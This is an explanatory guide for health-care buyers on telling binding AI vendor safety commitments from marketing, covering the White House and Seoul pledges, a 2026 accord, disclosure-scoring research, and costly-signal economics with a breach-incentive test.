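# AI vendors' safety commitments: how a customer can tell a binding promise from marketing

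## What AI vendors promise, and why customers cannot check it themselves

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems promise to test a model before they release it, to withhold one that proves too dangerous, to let outside experts examine it, and to tell customers when something has gone wrong. A safety commitment is a statement that a vendor will do something, or refrain from doing something, to limit harm from its AI systems. The most ambitious ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most of these commitments began as voluntary, and a customer who relies on one usually has to take the vendor's word that it is keeping the commitment.

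A hospital that wants software to draft summaries of patients' records is now making an ordinary purchase. In May and June 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the firm KLAS Research interviewed 27 American health-care leaders. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 93% said their organisations had deployed AI from outside vendors, and 52% had deployed tools that write clinical notes. The sample is small, but it is hardly in doubt that health-care organisations commonly use vendors' AI.

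Such a hospital often deals with two companies. It signs with a specialist vendor, whose product may run on a frontier developer's model. The vendor makes promises about the accuracy of summaries, while the developer makes promises about matters such as what it will do if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. A promise by one company does not bind the other, so the hospital has to keep track of who promised what.

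### Where the promises appear

The hospital will meet these promises in six sorts of document:

- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the subject of these policies as catastrophic risks, which leaves out most of what worries a hospital, such as an invented drug allergy.
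- With each major model the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on its tests, their results and the safeguards it has added.
- The usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. Many of the obligations in it fall on the customer, and the vendor's own promise is mostly that it will enforce the rules.
- In a multi-company pledge, several developers sign the same text, typically with a government as host.
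- A certificate records an outside body's finding that the company meets a published standard, often one for management processes and not for the behaviour of any particular model.
- The contract is the one document on the list that the hospital itself signs.

Mondaq's *Before You Sign The AI Contract*, a checklist for health-care executives, warns that a vendor's main agreement may differ from its online terms on a matter as basic as the use of patient data. It also advises buyers to write any feature that drove the purchase into the agreement, since the feature may otherwise exist only in the sales material.

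In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Sixteen companies agreed to further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first laws requiring large developers to disclose safety information, including California's, followed in 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight.

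### Four kinds of statement

It helps to consider each sentence in any document separately, because statements on the same page can need quite different evidence.

Some promises are claims about what the product does today. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries, advertised a severe hallucination rate (how often the software makes up something serious) of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had described its products correctly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Settling a claim like this would take a measurement that states how many summaries were checked, who checked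 them, and which errors counted as severe. Pieces itself said that the industry lacks a system for classifying hallucinations by risk. Without one, a vendor can choose its own definition of "severe", which largely determines the rate it reports.

Customers cannot confirm a vendor's promise about its future conduct by testing the product. At a summit at Bletchley in England in 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The best evidence in such a case is a record of events from whoever was expecting the access. Whether the three had broken their promise or were just slow depends on whether the promise had a date.

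Conditional promises take the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y". In Seoul the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to AGORA's copy of the text (2024). A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company's framework requires a stated response. The buyer needs evidence of whether the model reached the threshold and what the company did next. The first is harder to check because the company sets the threshold and usually runs the test too. A company can also keep such a promise for years without any effort if the condition is never met, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem.

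Conditional promises do have a merit. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows what AI developers do about extreme risks, points out that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what a developer should do when a particular warning sign appears. It also suggests that a developer could commit to a costly measure on the condition that it gets assurance that every other frontier developer will do the same. That seems sensible for the industry, but it makes checking harder for a customer, who would need to know what several companies were doing.

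Some commitments are only aspirations. The Seoul signatories also said that they would build frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges". It is hard to think of evidence that would show a company had failed at this, and a buyer could at most look at how much money and staff the company gave to it. Aspirations are harder to spot when they come with a deadline. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported what the White House announced after officials met the signatories of the White House accord on 3 December 2026. The companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Hiring the auditor is a promise of conduct, but the committee meeting is an aspiration, because a company that never holds it can still say that it aimed to.

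### Why the buyer is at a disadvantage

Most of what a frontier developer promises concerns what happens inside the company, such as how it trained the model, which dangerous abilities it found, and how its staff use unreleased models. The customer sees little beyond the service's answers. The developer may have legitimate reasons for keeping the rest secret. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that disclosing the information that would show a developer to be harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He adds that outsiders struggle to verify safety even for much narrower products, and gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during official emissions tests. An AI developer could similarly deceive an auditor through its choice of which model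 to show.

Outside researchers also have to rely on what companies disclose. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies' disclosures against the 2023 commitments. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have poor security, or good security that it has not disclosed, and a customer cannot tell which. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet them.

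Governments sometimes see more than customers do, but customers gain little from it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for the US government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer volunteers (Newsday, 2026). Three months later, the framework for these reviews was still confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, asked the president to publish it. Without the framework, a hospital told that a model had gone through federal review would not have known what the reviewers were looking for.

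A hospital can test an AI product itself to some extent, and most do. Among the organisations in the UPMC and KLAS interviews that had deployed outside AI tools, 92% had evaluated them. However, only 44% of the leaders reported having a dedicated testing environment, and most relied on analytics tools that came with their electronic record system or from a vendor. They also disagreed about what "validation" meant. Some meant checking that a workflow ran properly, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and clinical safety over time. Guidance for buyers tends to send them back to the vendor for information. Legal 500's *Part 2: AI Procurement In Healthcare* (2026), which explains principles from two Ontario regulators, lists what a health-care provider should try to obtain, including error rates, test methods, known limitations and sources of training data. The list is good, but the vendor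 measures and supplies nearly everything on it.

Testing a language model is also more laborious than testing most software, because the same question can get different answers. In a Mount Sinai-led study, researchers repeatedly gave 20 models prepared clinical cases that contained unsafe instructions. In 80.4% of matched groups of ten runs, the model gave the same category of response every time, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. Some of the remaining groups switched between safe and potentially harmful choices. The cases were multiple-choice exercises, and the researchers do not claim to estimate risk in a working hospital. Still, one acceptable answer in a demonstration is weak evidence that the next will be acceptable. The team generated more than 10 million outputs, and few hospitals will test on that scale before signing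 a contract.

The main difficulty is that serious failures are rare. Suppose a hospital produces 100 summaries a day, or 36,500 a year, and the software makes exactly 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, the ceiling that Pieces advertised. The hospital should expect 0.365 severe errors a year. If errors are independent, it has about a 69% chance of seeing none (e to the power of −0.365). If the true rate is three times as high, that chance is still about 33%. A year with no severe errors is therefore only about twice as likely at the advertised rate as at the tripled one.

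To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need roughly 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error. (By the statistical rule of three, no failures in *n* trials puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*.) That would take more than eight years, during which clinicians would have to check every summary and the vendor could not change the software. The vendor is far better placed to measure the rate. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries across its clients, which would include about 54 severe errors at the advertised maximum rate. A hospital's own experience also provides no data on the harms that safety frameworks address, such as a model helping with a weapon or a large cyberattack.

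### A working definition of marketing

Because buyers have to rely heavily on vendors' statements, they need a way to judge how much to trust each one. A workable test is to call a statement marketing if the vendor would make it even if it were false.

The reason is a matter of simple probability. A statement should change the buyer's mind only so far as an honest vendor is more likely to make it than a dishonest one:

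odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose the hospital thinks a vendor's safety controls are as likely to work as not. If every vendor claims that its controls work, hearing the claim leaves those odds even. If every vendor with working controls would make the claim, but only one in five of the others would, hearing it raises the odds that the controls work to five to one. This requires something that deters the other four in five from making the claim. Economists call a claim with such a deterrent a costly signal.

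Marketing in this sense may be true. Customers learned almost nothing new from the testing commitment the companies made to the White House in 2023. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* observed that the companies would have tested their models before release anyway, and that the commitment did not specify what the testing would look like or who would do it.

The 2026 accord has a similar weakness. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the signatories' declaration that four layers of controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method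 of testing. Companies with good controls and companies with bad ones could both have signed it, so customers cannot tell them apart by the signature alone. The auditors' findings might eventually show the difference, if customers get to read them.

This definition is awkward to apply because it depends on what the vendor would have said in circumstances the buyer never observes, and nobody can look that up. The buyer can instead ask three questions to judge whether anything would have stopped the vendor from making the same statement if it were false.

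- What would count as breaking the promise? Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported. A company that writes the definition can usually stay inside it.
- Who would notice? Sometimes it has to be the customer. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a nonprofit that is seeking hospitals to help it work out how to evaluate AI devices after deployment, has advised buyers to decide how they would spot a malfunction and who may switch the device off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).
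- What would it cost the vendor? Under the accord there is no stated penalty, so the cost is whatever customers, investors and the press choose to impose.

A strong answer to one question cannot make up for a failure on another. If no one can say what counts as a breach, or no one can detect one, even a ruinous penalty will not deter a vendor, because the vendor never expects to pay it. The Pieces figure does fairly well on the first question, provided "severe" has an agreed meaning, because it is a number that could turn out to be wrong. It does badly on the second because a single hospital could hardly have checked it. The challenge came from a state investigation. As for consequences, the settlement required clearer disclosure to customers and carried no financial penalty, though the company called the attorney general's publicity "damaging".

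## Turning a safety statement into a claim that could be found false

Many safety commitments do not make clear, at least on a first reading, what would count as breaking them. The way to find out is to take one sentence of the vendor's document at a time and answer eight questions about it, using only the words on the page:

1. Who acts? The answer should be a named company, and it should be clear which of its models the promise covers.
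2. What will the company do? A company can plainly fail to "test", "publish" or "withhold" something. It is much harder to fail to "support" or "empower" something.
3. Under what condition does it have to act?
4. By when, or how often?
5. Who decides whether the condition has arisen, and whether the company has done enough?
6. What evidence will outsiders see?
7. What escape clauses are there? An escape clause is wording that lets a vendor depart from a promise without formally breaking it, such as "where appropriate".
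8. Who may change the text, and with how much notice?

Where the document gives no answer, the buyer should write "not stated" rather than assume what a reasonable company would do. The vendor will supply the missing answer later, when it knows which answer suits it, although the gap is not evidence of bad faith.

Whether a promise constrains a company can depend on which models it covers. When seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, the promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could have released any number of slightly weaker models without the promises applying. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the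 White House?*, the study by Wang and colleagues that scored companies' disclosures.

### Reading the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page, so a buyer can apply all eight questions to it in an afternoon. Each company agrees to four layers of control, which Republic World quotes at length. First, the company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer wants) during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that hack into systems. Second, an internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and ensure that the company deals with the findings.

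Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did the heads of AMD and Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A hospital that buys an AI product from Microsoft therefore has no promise from Microsoft under the accord. Company names also need checking, because by December the White House listed SpaceX as a participant in place of xAI.

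The promised actions are vaguer than they look, mostly because of the phrase "operating as intended". The auditor assesses whether the controls do what the company meant them to do. If a developer intends its monitoring to catch only the crudest hacking attempts, an honest auditor could report that the monitoring operates as intended, and the customer would learn very little about whether the model is safe to connect to a hospital's network. "Robust", the accord's word for the internal controls, has the same problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly favours the accord, asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are robust, and finds no answer.

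CNA reported that at their December meeting with the administration, the companies agreed to form the internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for hiring the auditor. They agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. These dates are an improvement because a company can miss them. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and no date has emerged for the auditor's first assessment. Oddly, the auditor may also be in place a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the companies stressed the need to develop standards for such audits and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

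Nobody outside the companies is responsible for ruling on whether they have kept their commitments. President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, but its role is to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An analysis in the National Law Review points out that there are no penalties, no supervising agency and no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence. The companies also don't have to publish the audit reports, so a company may tell customers that it passed without showing them what the auditor wrote.

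The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, so they can make the promise stricter or looser without changing the accord's text. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law would take away some of that control, but the signatories set no date or condition for supporting one.

### How much vagueness flexibility can justify

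There is a decent case for leaving some of this open, because methods for testing frontier models change quickly. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. Banks and public companies already use a similar chain of management controls, internal checks, outside checks and board oversight, so directors would have experience to draw on. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented the accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards. The companies added the December dates about nine weeks after signing, which gives his view some support, since Congress would have struggled to amend a law that fast.

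The Cato Institute argues that companies can choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them, and that these auditors may find a faulty process before it hurts anyone. If something does go wrong, Cato argues, courts will have a better record for telling recklessness from an accident. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise.

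Critics see the same freedom as the problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a practising auditor argued that the accord needs rules for auditors, since a credible market would stop those who do poor work from undercutting those who do good work. Cato itself worries about what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to sign.

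The need for flexibility is a good reason not to prescribe exactly how to test a model for hacking, because this year's test may be useless next year. But a duty to publish the auditor's conclusion would not go out of date when the tests changed, so flexibility is not much of a reason to keep that conclusion from customers. Cato says the auditor's scrutiny will assure the public that developers are meeting the highest standards of care, but this seems to require that the public find out what the auditor concluded and that someone has defined the standards.

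### The Seoul promise not to build or release

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul made a different kind of promise. They agreed not to build or release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below their thresholds. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that signed both the commitments and the accord.

The Seoul promise is about an outcome, while the accord is mostly about procedures. A developer that released a model it knew to be over its threshold, with no adequate safeguards, would have broken the Seoul promise. Under the accord, a developer could have all four layers operating, receive a damning report from its auditor, and keep selling the model while it worked on a fix. The board committee has to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord sets no deadline and has no rule about what happens to the model in the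 meantime.

The Seoul commitments look weaker on who decides. Companies set their own thresholds and need input from "trusted actors", such as their home governments, only "as appropriate". A footnote says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't specify who should be able to do this. The thresholds are part of each company's own safety framework, which the signatories expected to evolve, and they promised only to explain changes publicly. So a company that raises a threshold, gives its reasons, and then releases the model has arguably kept its promise.

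The Seoul text does better on evidence, because the signatories undertook to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France, and anyone could check whether they had. They also promised public transparency about how they carried out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. This exception is reasonable in principle, but the company itself weighs its commercial secrets against society's benefit. A buyer can easily check that a framework exists but can hardly check whether the company ever held back a model because of it, since a cancelled model leaves no public trace unless the company announces it.

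### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues did something close to the eight-question reading on the 2023 White House commitments, at a scale no buyer would attempt. By the time of their study 16 companies had signed, Apple being the last, in July 2024. The eight commitments covered:

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
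- securing model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- reporting publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety
- researching risks to society
- using AI on society's greatest challenges

The White House text was three pages long and contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers divided it into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, and took the wording of each from the text itself. For example, one sentence in the commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The researchers then decided what would count as evidence for each indicator. To get the point for empowering trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team publicly, and its documents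 had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Each company received 1 or 0 on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored everything independently, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 scores, or 75.6%. In the other quarter of cases, they disagreed about whether a company's documents showed that it had kept a promise only a few words long. The paper calls 75.6% substantial agreement, which seems generous for yes-or-no scores, because two people handing out points at random, at about the study's average rate, would agree roughly half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

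OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) followed, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 52%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off at the end of 2024, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies were already doing.

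Meta and Nvidia were among the 11 companies with zero for the security of model weights, the commitment with the lowest average. (The paper's abstract puts that average at 17% and its results section at 22.9%, but the higher figure cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

The table shows what companies had to do to earn a point on some of the indicators.

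| Indicator | Companies with the point, out of 16 | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 | Public documents about the model |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| Share information on risks through a forum | 7 | Mostly, membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Share information with government | 2 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements to give the institute access to their models |
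| Red-team for every risk in the commitment | 2 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's exercises |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic's statement that it has one |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | No company's evidence was enough |

Every company reported its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly reward such reporting, so companies also have a commercial reason to do it.

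### Why the scores measure disclosure

OpenAI's 83% is based only on material the company deliberately published, so it doesn't show that the company kept 83% of its promises. The researchers left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly for fairness, since each company then controlled its own score. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored badly on them.

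Points can mislead in the other direction. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat all companies alike, the researchers credited constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Companies also received points for promises that did not apply to them. The commitment on marking audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the 16 companies made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%.

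The study is still useful to a buyer, who can learn more from the individual indicators than from the total. Two of the five points OpenAI missed were for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. A hospital choosing software for patients' records would probably care more about those two than about most of the other 28, but the total weights every indicator equally. The hospital should check current documents before holding this against OpenAI, because the scores describe each company's flagship model at the end of 2024.

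A more direct approach is to ask the companies, as *MIT Technology Review* did a year after the first signing. Six of the seven original signatories replied. Wang and colleagues report that their findings largely agree with the magazine's, including thin evidence on information sharing and public reporting. But the companies supplied the evidence for both, so the agreement only modestly supports either set of findings.

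The researchers' main advice to governments would be just as useful to a buyer. A commitment should specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. It should also suit the company making it, since some of the 16 companies largely do not develop models and had few weights to protect. The researchers also suggest that, six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment and whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

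### One promise rewritten

The accord's third layer is a good candidate for rewriting, because an outside assessment is potentially the most useful thing in it. As signed, each company will "partner with" an auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls "are operating as intended". Here is an invented version that answers all eight questions, with dates and periods chosen only for illustration:

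> By 30 June 2027, and every six months after that, the company will have an auditor test the controls meant to stop its most capable released model from entering computer systems without permission. The auditor must do no other work for the company. It will choose the tests and decide whether each control meets a minimum standard that the company publishes before testing begins. Within 30 days of each deadline, the company will publish the auditor's full conclusion, the number of tests and the number of failures. The auditor may remove details that would help an attacker, but must state where it has done so. If the company has not fixed a failed control within 30 days of publication, it will switch off the model's ability to operate other software until the control passes. The company may change this promise only with 90 days' public notice, and only for models it has not yet released.

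The first report would be due on 30 July 2027. If it had not appeared by the next day, the company would have broken its promise, and a hospital could confirm this without access to the model or technical knowledge. The rule about switching off a feature is nearly as easy to check, because customers would notice whether the feature was off. They would still have to trust the quality of the auditor's tests.

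Few vendors would sign this as written, and some of their objections would be fair. A vendor might say that 30 days is too short to fix a difficult fault, or that an abrupt shutdown would itself endanger patients whose hospital relies on the feature. It could propose 60 days or a gradual withdrawal instead, and the promise would still be testable. If it refuses any deadline and any outside judge, it probably expects the original wording to let it decide for itself when to act and whether it has kept its promise.

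The rewritten promise could still be weak, because the company writes the minimum standard and could set it so low that every control passes. The hospital, or an adviser it trusts, would have to read the standard to find out.

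## Working out what breaking the promise would cost the vendor

A company might still break the rewritten promise about hacking controls, even though anyone could see that it had. How far a buyer should rely on a promise depends partly on what the vendor would lose by breaking it. Economists and political scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and governments, and much of what they found also applies to AI vendors.

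### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether or not it is true. A sales representative can say "patient safety is our first priority" as easily about a dangerous product as about a safe one.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not and is affected by how the receiver responds to the message. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. How much the receiver learns depends on how far their interests agree. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, but the message tells the receiver nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss.

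A hospital and its vendor share some interests but not all. If the vendor warns against using its note-writing software to calculate drug doses, the hospital can usually believe it, because the vendor has little to gain from discouraging a safe use. If the vendor says the notes are highly accurate, the hospital learns much less, because the vendor wants the sale whether or not they are.

Few business statements are pure cheap talk, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. A vendor's claim is closer to verifiable disclosure when making it falsely would expose the vendor to a lawsuit or an embarrassing audit.

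A costly signal deters insincere senders because it would cost them more than it costs sincere ones. In the classic example, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer cannot tell which applicants are productive. Some would produce 1 unit of value and others 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the others only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

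A less productive applicant gets 2 − *y\** by studying and 1 by not studying, so these applicants won't study if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − *y\**/2 by studying, which beats 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. The qualification therefore separates the two groups only if *y\** is between 1 and 2. At 0.8 everyone would get it, and at 2.5 nobody would. In that range, the employer can learn something about applicants' productivity from their education, even though it doesn't make anyone more productive.

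Spence emphasises that the signal works only because it is easier for the more productive applicants to obtain. If both groups found it equally hard, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing, however demanding the course. In general, a signal that separates sincere vendors from insincere ones must be worth sending only for the sincere ones.

A safety certificate helps customers identify careful vendors only if careless ones would find it too expensive to get. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate costs any applicant $2 million and brings in $5 million of business. Every vendor will buy one, so customers will learn only that a vendor could pay the fee. Now suppose the certifier checks that a vendor's controls work, and a careless vendor would have to spend another $6 million to build them. The certificate would cost that vendor $8 million, more than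 it brings in, so the vendor would not apply. A buyer should therefore ask what a careless vendor would have had to do to get the certificate, and should pay little attention to the fee.

### Four ways to make a promise costly

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*. The brief describes four kinds of costly signal. The table lists them, with one of the brief's AI examples for each.

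| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether the cost depends on what it does later | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
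| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes: it can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

Two of the four costly signaling mechanisms come from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which is about how leaders convince other states that they mean what they say. A leader can tie his hands by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning, or sink costs by mobilising troops. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that these differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Each property has two possible values, which gives four combinations, so he added the missing two.

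Real signals usually combine different kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Similarly, an AI developer with a testing laboratory pays once for the building and every year for the staff. The yearly payments are a weaker assurance than they look if the developer can stop making them. A promise to fund safety testing for five years therefore needs additional backing, such as a contract with an outside laboratory that is expensive for the developer to cancel.

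The mechanisms also differ in whether they give the vendor any reason to keep its word. Money that a developer has already spent on a laboratory does not stop it from ignoring the results. The spending is evidence of good intentions only if a developer that planned to ignore the results would not have built the laboratory, and such a developer might well have built it to help sell its models. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, distinguish signals that convey information about the sender from signals that change its incentives. Their paper is about how the United States might reassure rival governments that it would not use powerful AI against them, but two problems they describe also affect companies.

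The gain from breaking a promise may grow over time. An insincere vendor can keep its word while it has little to gain from breaking it, then break it when the gain is large enough. For example, a developer might promise to delay risky releases while it leads the market, but have much more to lose by keeping that promise once a competitor overtakes it. A fixed penalty may also become trivial as the company grows, which is a reason to prefer penalties that rise with revenue.

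The vendor's intentions may also change. A sincere chief executive can resign or change their mind. Patell and Guest show that a signal that would be credible if the sender's intentions were fixed can fail to convince if those intentions might change. So evidence that today's managers are sincere is worth less to a buyer signing a ten-year contract than to one signing a one-year contract.

Some promises avoid both problems because the vendor gives up the ability to break them. Patell and Guest call such actions foreclosure guarantees. For example, a vendor that promises a hospital it won't train its models on patients' records could run its software entirely on the hospital's own computers, with no outside connection. A new chief executive or a bigger temptation would then matter little, because the vendor would never receive the records.

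Buyers should also be wary of their own reactions. Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. He varied which of four kinds of cost the threat carried and the size of that cost (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale), then asked how likely the country was to follow through. High costs of all four kinds made the threat more credible, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. High sunk costs persuaded people even though the description said the country could not recover them whatever it did. The experiment measured beliefs about an imaginary country, so it cannot show that those beliefs were wrong. But it suggests that a large safety budget may impress customers whether or not it gives the vendor any reason to keep a particular promise.

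### A simple test

The argument so far can be boiled down to four quantities:

- *G* is what the vendor would gain by abandoning the promise, for example from releasing a model three months earlier.
- *p* is the chance that someone detects a secret breach.
- *L* is what the vendor would lose if that happened, including fines, damages and lost customers.
- *A* is what it would cost the vendor to amend the promise openly, so that it no longer has to keep it.

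A vendor that cares only about money has three options. If it keeps the promise, it gains nothing extra. If it breaks the promise secretly, it can expect to gain *G* − *pL*, since it gets *G* for certain and loses *L* with probability *p*. If it amends the promise openly, it gains *G* − *A*. Keeping the promise is the best option only if neither of the others makes a profit, which means that *G* must be no larger than *pL* and no larger than *A*:

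*G* ≤ the smaller of *pL* and *A*

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. In every row, the vendor would gain 200 by abandoning the promise and lose 500 if it were caught breaking the promise secretly.

| *p* | *pL* | *A* | The vendor's best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 300 | Break the promise secretly, for an expected gain of 150 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 300 | Keep the promise |
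| 0.8 | 400 | 50 | Amend the promise openly, for a gain of 150 |

A vendor's expected loss from a secret breach is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught, so neither verification nor penalties can deter a breach without the other. With a loss of 500, the chance of detection has to reach 0.4 before a secret breach stops being worthwhile. If the chance stayed at 0.1, the loss would have to be 2,000 to have the same effect. If *G* rose to 600, even certain detection would not deter a vendor that stood to lose only 500.

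Buyers are most likely to overlook the last row. The vendor faces the same strict monitoring and heavy loss as in the row above, but it does not need to risk a secret breach because it can publish a new version of its policy and put up with some criticism. An easy right to amend therefore cancels the effect of both verification and penalties. Frontier developers do revise their safety frameworks, so this is a practical concern.

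Making a promise hard to amend could lock a vendor into tests that have stopped being useful. A promise should ideally be easy to strengthen but hard to weaken. The invented promise about hacking controls partly achieved this, because changes to it applied only to models that the company had not yet released.

No buyer can estimate these quantities accurately, least of all *G*, but a rough ranking is often enough. A promise fails the test if either *pL* or *A* is clearly small compared with the temptation to break it. The White House Accord states no penalty and does not require companies to publish the auditors' reports, so *pL* looks small for most of its promises.

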